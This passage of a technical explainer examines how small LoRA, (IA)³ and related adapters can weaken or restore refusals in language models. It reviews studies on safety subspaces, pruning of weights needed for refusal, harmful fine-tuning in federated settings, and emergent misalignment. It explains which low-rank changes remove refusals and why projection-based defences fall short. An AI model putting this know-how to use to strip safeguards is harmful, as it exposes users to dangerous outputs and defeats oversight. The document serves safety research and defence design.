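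Unloading an adapter restores the original model's refusals but also removes what the adapter learned about its task. Suppose a hospital trains an adapter on medical questions and the model loses some of its refusals. The hospital cannot easily restore the refusals without losing the medical training, because the same matrices B and A hold both changes. It can run the original model or the adapted one. Confirming that the backbone file is unchanged does not show how the model answers while the adapter is loaded.

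Merging replaces the stored W₀ with W₀ + BA, so the backbone and the adapter are no longer separate. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract BA to recover W₀, but only approximately, because the stored sum is rounded, with larger errors in lower-precision number formats. The merged matrix alone is not enough to identify W₀, because infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same sum.

The other two adapters differ in how easily an operator can reverse them. The operator can undo a merged (IA)³ adapter by dividing each rescaled row or column by its multiplier, but a row or column multiplied by zero is lost. Normalisation tuning overwrites the original vector g from the start, so the operator needs a saved copy to restore it.

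After an adapter is merged, the "frozen backbone" may no longer be the original model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained rank-32 LoRA adapters that made models misaligned, merged each one into its base model, and then trained a new adapter on well-behaved examples. The backbone was frozen while the new adapter trained, but it was now the misaligned model, so removing the new adapter would bring the misaligned model back. The same could happen in a federation that merges its adapter after one project and starts the next project from the result. If the first project weakened the model's refusals, freezing the backbone in the second would preserve the weakened version.

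### Four meanings of "small"

Safety depends on the model behaving much as it did before, and a small adapter does not guarantee this, whether "small" refers to the number of trained parameters or to the rank or norm of the change the adapter makes to a weight matrix. A low-rank change acts along few independent directions. The norm measures the change's overall size, and the usual choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Smallness in these senses is therefore not enough to support the more careful version of the argument, which is that the adapter changes what the model computes but is too small to change it much.

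In federated experiments by Li and colleagues, normalisation tuning and (IA)³ each trained less than 0.01% of a model's parameters. When some clients trained on harmful data, the attack success rate (ASR) still typically reached 40% to 60% with both methods. LoRA trained more than 50 times as many parameters as (IA)³, and its ASR exceeded 70% in most cases. LoRA did more damage, but the increase was far smaller than the increase in trained parameters.

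Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by decomposing a frozen matrix into its main input directions V, its main output directions U and their strengths Σ. It then adds

UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

Here P₁ to Pₖ are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, which many layers can share. These numbers control how the model recombines directions already present in the backbone's frozen weights. The update therefore comes mostly from the backbone, and the adapter only has to supply a few numbers.

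Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Part of this gain may reflect prompting or answer formatting, because the model scored 88% before this training in another of the paper's GSM8K evaluations. But the effect also appears on harder problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained.

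These results come from reinforcement learning, whereas most federated clients train on example answers. When Morris and colleagues trained on example answers, 13 parameters raised GSM8K accuracy to only 83%, and 120 parameters to 84%. Their experiments show that a very small adapter can change behaviour substantially, but they tested mathematics, not refusals, so they don't show how few parameters it takes to remove safety behaviour.

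The number of parameters doesn't determine the rank of the change either. When (IA)³ rescales the rows of W₀ by a vector s, the new matrix is diag(s)W₀, where diag(s) has the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The change is therefore

diag(s)W₀ − W₀ = (diag(s) − I)W₀

where I is the identity matrix. If W₀ is invertible, the rank of this change equals the number of multipliers that differ from one. Moving all 4,096 multipliers even slightly gives a change of rank 4,096, the maximum for a matrix of that size. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 16 times as many trained numbers, but its change cannot exceed rank 8.

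*HyperAdapt* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) uses this property by rescaling both the rows and the columns. In many layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the resulting change had nearly the highest possible rank. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the small language model RoBERTa-Large averaged 86.9 with HyperAdapt and 85.0 with a rank-1 LoRA adapter that had the same number of trained parameters.

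Adding a LoRA update to a rescaled matrix doesn't make the total change low-rank. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which an invertible N by N matrix is multiplied by a single factor other than zero or one. If an adapter then adds a change of rank r, the total change has a rank of at least N − r, which is 4,088 for N = 4,096 and r = 8.

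An adapter can make high-rank changes and still be inflexible. *ScaLoRA* (2025) makes this point about HiRA, a method that multiplies each frozen weight by the matching entry of a low-rank matrix. HiRA's changes can have high rank, but they form a set with far fewer dimensions than the full matrix has entries. Similarly, (IA)³ can make a change of rank 4,096, but 4,096 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries of that change.

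An adapter's rank alone is a poor guide to its strength, because a change along a single direction can have any norm. In the experiments by Rao and colleagues on risky financial advice, the single rank-1 adapter had α = 256, and the rank-32 adapters had α = 64. The usual scaling factor, α/r, would multiply BA by 256 for the rank-1 adapter and by 2 for the rank-32 adapters. The final norm of either change can't be determined from these settings, because training could have kept the entries of B and A small enough to compensate.

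A lower-rank adapter can even produce a larger change in behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examines emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to write insecure code. As the LoRA rank increased from 1 to 8, 32 and 64, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell steadily, almost to zero, and approached the result of full fine-tuning. One interpretation in the paper is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general misaligned persona that the model already contains and that happens to produce some insecure code. The pattern did not appear in smaller models, so it is not a general rule about low-rank adapters.

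### How a rank-one update can reverse a refusal

An idealised calculation shows how a low-rank update with a small norm can have a large effect. Let W₀ be a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random entries with mean zero and variance 1/4,096. The squared entries add up to about 4,096² × 1/4,096 = 4,096, so the Frobenius norm is about 64. A rank-one update uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors, has a norm of 1, about 1.6% of the norm of W₀.

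For an input x of length 1, the output W₀x of the frozen matrix also has a length of about 1. That output is spread over 4,096 directions, so its component along any one of them, including u, is typically about 1/64. The update adds (vᵀx)u, where vᵀx is the cosine of the angle between x and v. If x points along v, the cosine is 1 and the update adds 1 along u, about 64 times what W₀ typically produces there. At a cosine of 0.1, it adds 0.1, about 6.4 times the typical amount.

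An unrelated input usually has a cosine of about 1/64 with v, either positive or negative. For such an input, the update adds about as much along u as W₀ typically produces there, but it changes the whole output by only 1.6%. Someone who tests the model on ordinary prompts may not notice a change.

The effect is large because the update concentrates its norm in one input direction and one output direction. The table compares this update with two other changes to the same random matrix. The last column gives the largest distance each change can move the output for an input of length 1.

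| Change to W₀ | Trained numbers | Rank | Norm relative to W₀ | Largest shift in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IA)³ with each multiplier 5% above or below one | 4,096 | 4,096 | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Rank-one LoRA update | 8,192 | 1 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Random change to every weight | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 1.6% | About 0.03 |

The (IA)³ change has three times the norm of the rank-one update, but its effect on a single input is at most a tenth as large. This smaller effect does not show that (IA)³ is safe, because its multipliers can move much further than 5% from one.

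If later layers treat the component along u as evidence that a request is dangerous, an update could turn a refusal into an answer. Suppose the model refuses when a score that includes this component is above zero, with the score measured in units of 1/64, the typical size of the component. A harmful request that scores +3 is refused. If fine-tuning adds an update in the direction −u and the request has a cosine of 0.1 with v, the score falls by 6.4 to −3.4, and the model answers. A request that scores +10 would still be refused unless its cosine with v were above about 0.16. The same update can therefore remove some refusals and leave others in place, depending on how far each request scores above zero and how closely it aligns with v.

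The factor of 64 illustrates the geometry and is not an estimate for any actual model, because real weights and inputs are not random. Trained matrices are much stronger in some directions than in others, and the inputs to a given layer tend to resemble one another. Normalisation layers also rescale the signal, and later layers can amplify the change or cancel it.

Hu and colleagues made a comparable measurement on GPT-3 after adapting it to an ordinary task. One attention matrix in the middle of the network had a norm of 61.95, and its rank-4 update had a norm of 6.91, about 11% as large. The part of the frozen matrix that lay along the update's directions had a norm of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong as the backbone in those directions. A rank-64 adapter spread its change over more directions and was only about twice as strong as the matching part of the frozen matrix,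 with a norm of 3.57 compared with 1.90.

The measurement also shows how far a trained matrix is from a random one. The trained matrix had a norm of 21.67 along its own four strongest directions, 0.32 along the update's directions and 0.02 along four random directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but did not emphasise. Their result confirms that an adapter can dominate the backbone in a few directions, but they did not test refusals, so it does not show that safety behaviour depends on those directions.

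### Adapters that add safety behaviour

If a low-rank change can remove refusals, a different one should be able to add them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They mainly used two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to reason using the output of its larger R1 model. Both were good at mathematics and programming but often answered harmful requests. Further safety training can correct this but usually makes the model worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax".

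Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward layers. The training data paired each harmful request with a one-sentence thought about not answering, followed by a refusal. They measured safety as the share of safe answers to the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and reasoning with four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

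Full fine-tuning made both models safe but reduced their accuracy. With LoRA, the best versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original on every reasoning benchmark, and their safety score was about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and lost a little accuracy on each benchmark. These comparisons slightly favour LoRA because the team saved a version after each of ten passes through the data and reported the best ones. An operator who stops training at a preset point may get a slightly worse result.

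Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the difference to how many directions each method changes. They measured this with the stable rank, a rough count of the directions that carry most of a change. It is the squared Frobenius norm of the change divided by the square of its largest effect on an input of length 1. For full fine-tuning of the larger model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Since a rank-1 adapter was enough to teach refusals, much of the full change may have interfered with reasoning unnecessarily.

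Their tests of higher LoRA ranks partly support this explanation. Reasoning scores generally fell as the rank increased, as the explanation predicts. But safety also fell between rank 4 and rank 64, and full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. The team suspects that adapters of intermediate rank are harder to train.

LoRA worked less well on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, where it failed to balance safety and usefulness well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions depends on fewer directions than reasoning does, which leaves less room for a safety change that doesn't interfere with it. The model's size could also be part of the reason, since it was much smaller than the other two.

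*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports a similar repair, in which LoRA adapters on a few layers made four reasoning models significantly safer without reducing their reasoning performance. It also finds that training a model to reason can mask its original safety mechanisms without removing them. If this account is right, a model that has stopped refusing may still contain much of what it needs to refuse. That would be another reason why a small adapter can be enough, since it only has to make those mechanisms effective again.

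When the adapter supplies the refusals, keeping it separate makes them easier to remove. The frozen backbone is still the unsafe reasoning model, and anyone who has both files can run it without the adapter. Merging the adapter before release makes the refusals harder to detach, although a user who can obtain the original backbone can still go back to it. In federated fine-tuning, the refusals usually come from the backbone, so the operator can restore them by removing a separate adapter. If a developer instead supplied the refusals in an adapter that clients continued to train, every update would change the parameters that produce them.

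## Which parameter directions strongly affect safety

The calculation in which a rank-one update reverses a refusal assumed that later layers use one particular direction to detect danger. In a trained model, researchers have to find such directions by measurement, and different methods can pick out different directions in the same model.

A model's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Fine-tuning moves this point some distance in some direction. A high-impact subspace is a small set of directions, with all their combinations, along which a short move strongly changes the model's behaviour. When that behaviour is refusal, many papers call the subspace a "safety subspace". The name implies that these directions affect safety and little else, but researchers disagree about whether this is true.

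### Sensitivity and the Fisher information matrix

Suppose a chat model refuses a certain harmful request with a probability of 95%. A short step in most directions leaves that figure almost unchanged, but a step of the same length in a few directions might lower it to 60%. The Fisher information matrix, F, measures this sensitivity for every direction at once. It has one row and one column for each parameter:

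F = average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and g is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the parameters. The average is over a chosen set of prompts and the model's own answers to them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this matrix to estimate how much safety a model loses when fine-tuning moves its weights by d. They measure safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and the loss is the fall in that average. For a small displacement,

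loss ≈ ½ dᵀFd

The formula has no term proportional to d itself because Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts out giving the ideal answers with the ideal probabilities. The loss then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Since the loss starts at its minimum, its slope there is zero, and its curvature determines how much a small step raises it. No real chat model meets this assumption, but the paper extends its main results to weaker ones. The approximation holds only for short displacements, because its error grows with the cube of their length.

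Each eigenvector of F is a direction, and its eigenvalue gives the curvature along it. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and another is 0.01. The estimated damage from a step of length 0.1 is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 along the first eigenvector and 0.00005 along the second. If the approximation still held at that distance, a step along the flatter direction would have to be 100 times as long to do the same damage. Springer and colleagues define the high-impact subspace as the span of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvectors to include is a choice.

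For a model with 7 billion parameters, F would have 49 billion billion entries. Springer and colleagues therefore treated each weight matrix separately, compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and used 100 safe answers from BeaverTails. The eigenvalues fell steeply, as the theory requires, but only the fall among the largest ones is informative, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found a similar pattern in LoRA adapter parameters, where about eight eigenvectors accounted for 90% of the total. Random training data gave an almost flat spectrum.

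The formula gives the same loss for d and −d, so it cannot show whether a step weakens or strengthens refusals. It also does not show that a direction is specific to safety, because an eigenvector that dominates on harmful requests could also dominate on mathematics problems.

Springer and colleagues tested whether dᵀFd predicts harm. They fine-tuned two small models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, on seven datasets that ranged from dialogue summaries to openly harmful answers. A judge model scored each model's answers to AdvBench from 1 (harmless) to 5. When they trained all the weights, dᵀFd mostly separated the harmless datasets from the dangerous ones. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples, selected by a method that looks for ordinary data likely to damage safety. Training on these examples raised the Llama model's harm score from 1.11 to 3.70, but their dᵀFd did not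 stand out clearly.

The relation was no longer clear with LoRA. Training on risky financial advice raised the Llama model's harm score to 4.71, a much greater loss of refusals than Rao and colleagues saw in a larger Qwen model. Training on school mathematics left it at 1.10. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA creates new dominant directions in the weights, which a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning does not cover. The Fisher definition applies to both adapters and full fine-tuning, but computing the matrix before fine-tuning does not yet predict which adapters are dangerous.

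### Directions in which post-training moved the weights

Another definition starts from two published versions of the same model, the pretrained base model and the finished chat model. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in each weight matrix:

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

A singular value decomposition splits this difference into rank-one parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The output directions of the k strongest parts span the candidate subspace. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, then UUᵀ is the projection onto that subspace. Multiplying a later update by UUᵀ keeps the part that lies in the subspace, and multiplying it by I − UUᵀ removes that part.

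*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines this definition because several defences, including Safe LoRA, depend on it. Safety behaviour comes mostly from post-training, so the largest weight changes from that stage should include the ones that produce refusals.

But post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a format and hold a conversation, so the weight difference includes those changes too. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore built a second, narrower version by training base models only on BeaverTails answers labelled safe and subtracting the base weights from the result. Even in this version, a singular value measures how far training moved the weights in a direction, whereas a Fisher eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds to a small move. Training can move weights far in a direction that hardly affects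 the answers, so the two definitions may select different subspaces.

### The weights that refusal depends on

Removal tests work like lesion studies in neuroscience. If deleting certain weights stops a model from refusing but leaves its other abilities intact, those weights were necessary for refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this approach on Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Their paper is the source of the often repeated claim that safety depends on about 3% of a model's weights.

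Wei and colleagues scored each weight's importance as the absolute value of the product of the weight and the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers from Alpaca, then set to zero the weights that ranked high on refusals but not on ordinary answers.

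Wei and colleagues raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% by removing fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. This held for plain requests, for requests with an adversarial suffix, and for an attack that manipulates how the model samples its words. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language understanding stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the original model. For the two attacks alone, removing fewer than 1% of the weights was enough.

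The 3% figure is therefore correct, but the other 97% of the weights may also matter for safety. The figure is an upper limit on how many weights the team had to delete, after excluding those that ordinary answers also need. The model also lost more ability than the raw scores suggest. Random guessing on the six tests would score about 0.375, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove nearly 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. The team measured ASR by string matching on 100 AdvBench requests, so the result shares that method's weaknesses.

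The same paper's experiment with low-rank changes is closer to what a LoRA adapter does. For each matrix, Wei and colleagues found the output directions most active during refusals and those most active during ordinary answers. They then removed only the part of the refusal directions at right angles to the ordinary ones. Their summary figure is 2.5%, or fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions, but one of their examples involved far fewer. Removing six refusal directions while protecting 96 ordinary ones gave an ASR of 71% on plain requests and more than 90% under both attacks, while average accuracy remained at 0.58.

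Such a change has a rank of at most six in each matrix, and according to the paper, a LoRA update can implement it. The experiment therefore shows that a change of low enough rank to fit in an ordinary adapter can remove most refusals with little loss of ability, though it does not show that the change has a small norm.

When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights most important for refusal without protecting those needed for ordinary tasks, safety disappeared, but accuracy also fell to about 0.35. Removing only the strongest refusal direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38, about the level of guessing. The directions that matter most for refusal are also essential for producing sensible text, so a method can remove safety while preserving accuracy only if it excludes the directions that serve both.

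Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights protects a model during fine-tuning. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 94% with either none or 48% of the weights frozen, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where it reduced the ASR from 53% to 23%. These rates are far above the 5.2% that Qi and colleagues measured on AdvBench after training on Alpaca, so they depend heavily on the training set-up, but the comparison within the experiment is still informative. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, a client can remove refusals without altering the weights that a removal test would identify.

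### Testing whether the leading directions are specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues studied what happens when further fine-tuning changes a model along the directions that post-training changed most. They used five chat models from the Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) families. They trained one copy of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA to get a useful update, and another copy on 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails to get a harmful update.

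They then projected each update onto the leading singular directions and added only that part back to the chat model. They repeated this with two controls: an equal number of directions picked at random from the same decomposition, and directions taken from a random matrix. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness as the average score GPT-4o-mini gave to answers on AdvBench, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

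Neither the harmful update nor the mathematics update was concentrated in the leading directions. For both, the share of the update's squared norm that fell within the subspace rose in proportion to the number of directions, so a quarter of the directions held roughly a quarter of the update. The same was true of random directions. This is evidence against the leading directions being specific to safety, because the harmful update should then depend on them much more than the mathematics update does.

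The effects on behaviour were less even. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, with the full update for comparison. The random directions come from the same decomposition.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before → full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harm score, before → full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
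| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The leading quarter of the harmful update did more harm than the random quarter in all five models. The leading quarter of the mathematics update improved mathematics performance more than the random quarter in four of the five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions have a large effect on learning in general, and that the training data determines whether the effect is useful or harmful.

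They also say that the directions amplify both kinds of learning equally, but the figures don't fully support this. In Llama 2, the leading quarter retained 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for the random quarter. For mathematics, the shares were 40% and 30%. The leading directions may matter somewhat more for harmful learning than for useful learning in some models. The mathematics scores are too coarse to settle this, since several differences are only 0.01, about the sampling error of the test. But the table clearly shows that the leading directions affect useful learning as well as safety.

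In a second experiment, the team tried to clean a contaminated update, which is closer to what a defender would face. They trained on a mixture of 20% unsafe BeaverTails examples and 80% mathematics problems, then removed the part of the update that lay in the leading directions. As they removed more directions, both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell. Removing leading directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones but did not reduce harmfulness any faster, so this filter was worse for a defender than removing the same amount of the update at random.

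The paper's tables for the contaminated data are labelled as showing the opposite operation, keeping only the chosen directions, but they agree with this result. The full contaminated update raised Llama 2's mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and its harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the directions, accuracy was 0.25 and the harm score 2.15, and random directions gave almost the same values. No choice of directions in these tables preserved the full accuracy gain without the increase in harm.

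Safety-specific directions could still have existed outside the leading ones, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of different updates. Their overlap measure is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, post-training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap most, because the first adds safety and the second removes it. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. When the team replaced the developers' post-training with its own training on safe answers, that safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

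The useful and harmful updates overlap, perhaps partly because the team trained both from the same chat model with the same settings. This explanation is less convincing for the safety update, which started from the base model but still resembled the mathematics update more than the harmful one.

The main result held when Ponkshe and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model for safety with direct preference optimisation, a different method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. It also held when they projected one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model. In the two smaller Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed stable and refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below about 6%, so the lower harm scores did not come from a broken or overcautious model. However, all the experiments used full fine-tuning rather than adapters, and they tested only linear subspaces.

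### Evidence for separable safety structure

The best evidence that a safety-related mechanism can be separated from general ability comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 study. It examines the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once something has bypassed its refusals. In chat models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Orgad and colleagues identified the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

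Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several strong jailbreaks. The models largely kept their performance on knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning tests. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the models began to refuse too often. Excessive refusal does not fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because even with refusal disabled, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text instead of usable answers.

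Removing weights that Orgad and colleagues had found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights found for different harms overlapped substantially, but they shared hardly any weights with the set found for a trivia task. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The method failed to isolate factual knowledge, which suggests that it does not find a separable set of weights for whatever behaviour it is given.

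Separability was greater in chat models than in their pretrained versions, and it emerged gradually across the training stages of OLMo 3. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training not only adds refusals but also reorganises the weights behind harmful answers. They do not claim to have found the entire mechanism. A model that keeps only the selected weights does not work at all, and after pruning, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restores harmful answers.

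Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case for a low-rank safety subspace in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They measured gradients, the directions in which training would move the weights, in Llama, Mistral and Qwen chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Gradients from safety examples occupied far fewer directions than gradients from mathematics or programming examples, and the two kinds of gradient often pointed against each other. A single safety example was enough to estimate the main safety direction.

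This could explain why useful training weakens refusals, and it suggests removing the conflicting part of each gradient and keeping the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that their version of this method preserved performance on the new task and nearly all of the original safety. If that result holds widely, filtering need not reduce task performance much.

Low rank alone does not show that the directions are specific to safety. Refusals resemble one another much more than mathematical solutions do, and similar examples tend to produce similar gradients, so the low rank may partly reflect the uniformity of the data. The conflict between safety and task gradients is better evidence because it shows that they interact consistently. But it also means that the two kinds of training move the weights in opposite ways along shared directions.

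### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from applying the name "safety subspace" to different things.

| Study | What the study measured | What it found | Is it specific to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Sensitivity of safe answers to small changes in the weights | A few directions with high curvature | The definition does not require it |
| Wei and colleagues | Weights and ranks that refusals need and ordinary answers do not | Under 3% of weights, or under 2.5% of ranks | Partly, because the method excludes the overlap |
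| Ponkshe and colleagues | Directions in which post-training moved the weights most | Directions that amplify useful and harmful learning | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gradients from safety examples | A few directions, often opposed to task gradients | Largely, according to the paper |
| Orgad and colleagues | Weights needed to write harmful answers | 0.001% of weights or fewer | Largely, with some excess refusal |

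Wei and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. A model can have a small set of weights that refusals depend on and ordinary answers do not, while the directions that post-training changed most contribute to both. Wei and colleagues' 2024 paper contains evidence for both statements, since removing the strongest refusal directions without protecting those used for ordinary answers destroyed the model's general ability.

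Orgad and colleagues removed the ability to produce harmful answers, which makes a model safer, whereas Wei and colleagues removed the ability to refuse, which makes it less safe. Their percentages therefore measure different things, and the newer figure of 0.001% is not a correction of the older 3%.

Ponkshe and colleagues' general claim does conflict with the pruning studies. They report no evidence that any linear subspace captures safety on its own. But the pruning studies found sets of weights whose removal affected safety or harmful answers much more than general ability, and all possible changes to a fixed set of weights form a linear subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues have strong evidence against the subspaces they tested, which were built from singular directions, but it does not rule out a more selective subspace that a different method could find.

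In an appendix, they defend a narrower position. They accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a given model, but deny that this establishes a single safety-specific subspace that stays the same as the weights change. The pruning studies support them on stability. Freezing the critical weights did not stop fine-tuning from removing refusals, and fine-tuning restored the harmful answers that pruning had suppressed. Therefore, even if a mechanism can be separated in a finished model, it may not limit the effects of later training.

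The papers also differ on how much usefulness a filter removes. Ponkshe and colleagues expect any defence that projects out directions to reduce usefulness about as much as harmfulness, whereas Zhang and colleagues report almost no loss of usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered a finished update using directions from post-training, while Zhang and colleagues filtered each gradient during training using directions from safety examples. Guo and colleagues' strictest filter, which used Fisher directions, falls in between. It lost 4.4 points of a 24.5-point gain on new tasks and recovered about three quarters of the lost safety score. The loss of usefulness therefore seems to depend on how a defender chooses the directions, and it need not be proportional to the reduction in harmfulness.

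### What shared directions mean for an adapter

An update can do great damage along a direction whether or not that direction is specific to safety. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, an update that moves the weights by 0.1 along the sharp direction and by 1 along the flat one has an estimated safety loss of ½ × (100 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 1²) = 0.505. The sharp direction accounts for about 1% of the update's squared length but about 99% of the loss. An adapter that changes only a few directions can therefore be very damaging if one of them is sharp.

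Deleting the sharp component repairs most of the damage, reducing the safety loss from 0.505 to 0.005. If the task does not depend on that direction, task performance is unchanged. But if task performance improves by 5 for each unit of movement along the sharp direction and by 0.5 for each unit along the flat one, each component of the update improves the task by 0.5. Deleting the sharp component then halves the total improvement, from 1 to 0.5. The mathematics results of Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that real models have directions that affect both safety and task performance. Filtering the hospital's medical adapter could therefore remove some of the benefit of its medical training, though less than unloading the adapter would.

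LoRA trains two matrices, B and A, rather than their product BA. B starts at zero, and while it remains close to zero, small changes to A have almost no effect on the model, but they matter more as B grows. The high-impact directions in B and A can therefore shift during training even if those in the effective weights stay the same, so any list of the dangerous ones would need updating as the adapter changes. Most of the experiments on high-impact directions examined full weight matrices, so their results apply most directly to BA.

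## Why fine-tuning moves into those directions

If only a few directions strongly affect safety, most changes to a model should miss them. An adapter with 40 million parameters, about the size of Li and colleagues' LoRA adapter, can move in 40 million independent directions. Suppose that d = 1,000 of these n = 40 million directions make up the high-impact subspace. A random update favours no direction, so the subspace receives on average

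d/n = 1,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.0025%

of the update's squared length. With 1,000 directions, the share rarely differs from this average by more than about a tenth.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and derive the resulting safety loss. For a random step of length η, the expected loss is η²/2 times the average eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction. If each of the 1,000 sensitive directions has an eigenvalue of 100 and the others have none, a random step of length 0.1 causes an expected loss of 0.0000125, while a step of the same length inside the subspace causes a loss of 0.5. The random step would have to be 200 times as long to cause the same loss.

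Fine-tuning on harmless data has nevertheless raised the attack success rate (ASR) by tens of percentage points in some experiments. The calculation does not apply to those runs because it assumes a random direction, whereas training follows the gradient. For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A step of size η changes the matrix by −ηδxᵀ, so the layer's output for another input z shifts by −η(xᵀz)δ.

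A fine-tuning step affects another prompt to the extent that the prompt's internal signal resembles the training example's. A harmful request is also an instruction addressed to an assistant, so it has much in common with the ordinary instructions in a fine-tuning dataset.

### The first step of a LoRA adapter

Let G be the gradient for a full weight matrix. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. LoRA trains B and A instead, and the chain rule gives their gradients (leaving out the constant α/r):

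gradient for B = GAᵀ, gradient for A = BᵀG

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero too. The first step leaves A unchanged and sets B to −ηGAᵀ. The effective weights then change by

BA = −ηGAᵀA

The LoRA update is the task gradient filtered through AᵀA. Because A has only r rows, the filter keeps at most r input directions. It leaves the output side unchanged, so for a single example LoRA shifts the layer's output along the same δ as full fine-tuning would. Training on input x shifts the output for another input z by −η(Ax)ᵀ(Az)δ. A random A roughly preserves the angles between inputs, more accurately at higher ranks, so prompts that would shift together under full fine-tuning tend to shift together under LoRA.

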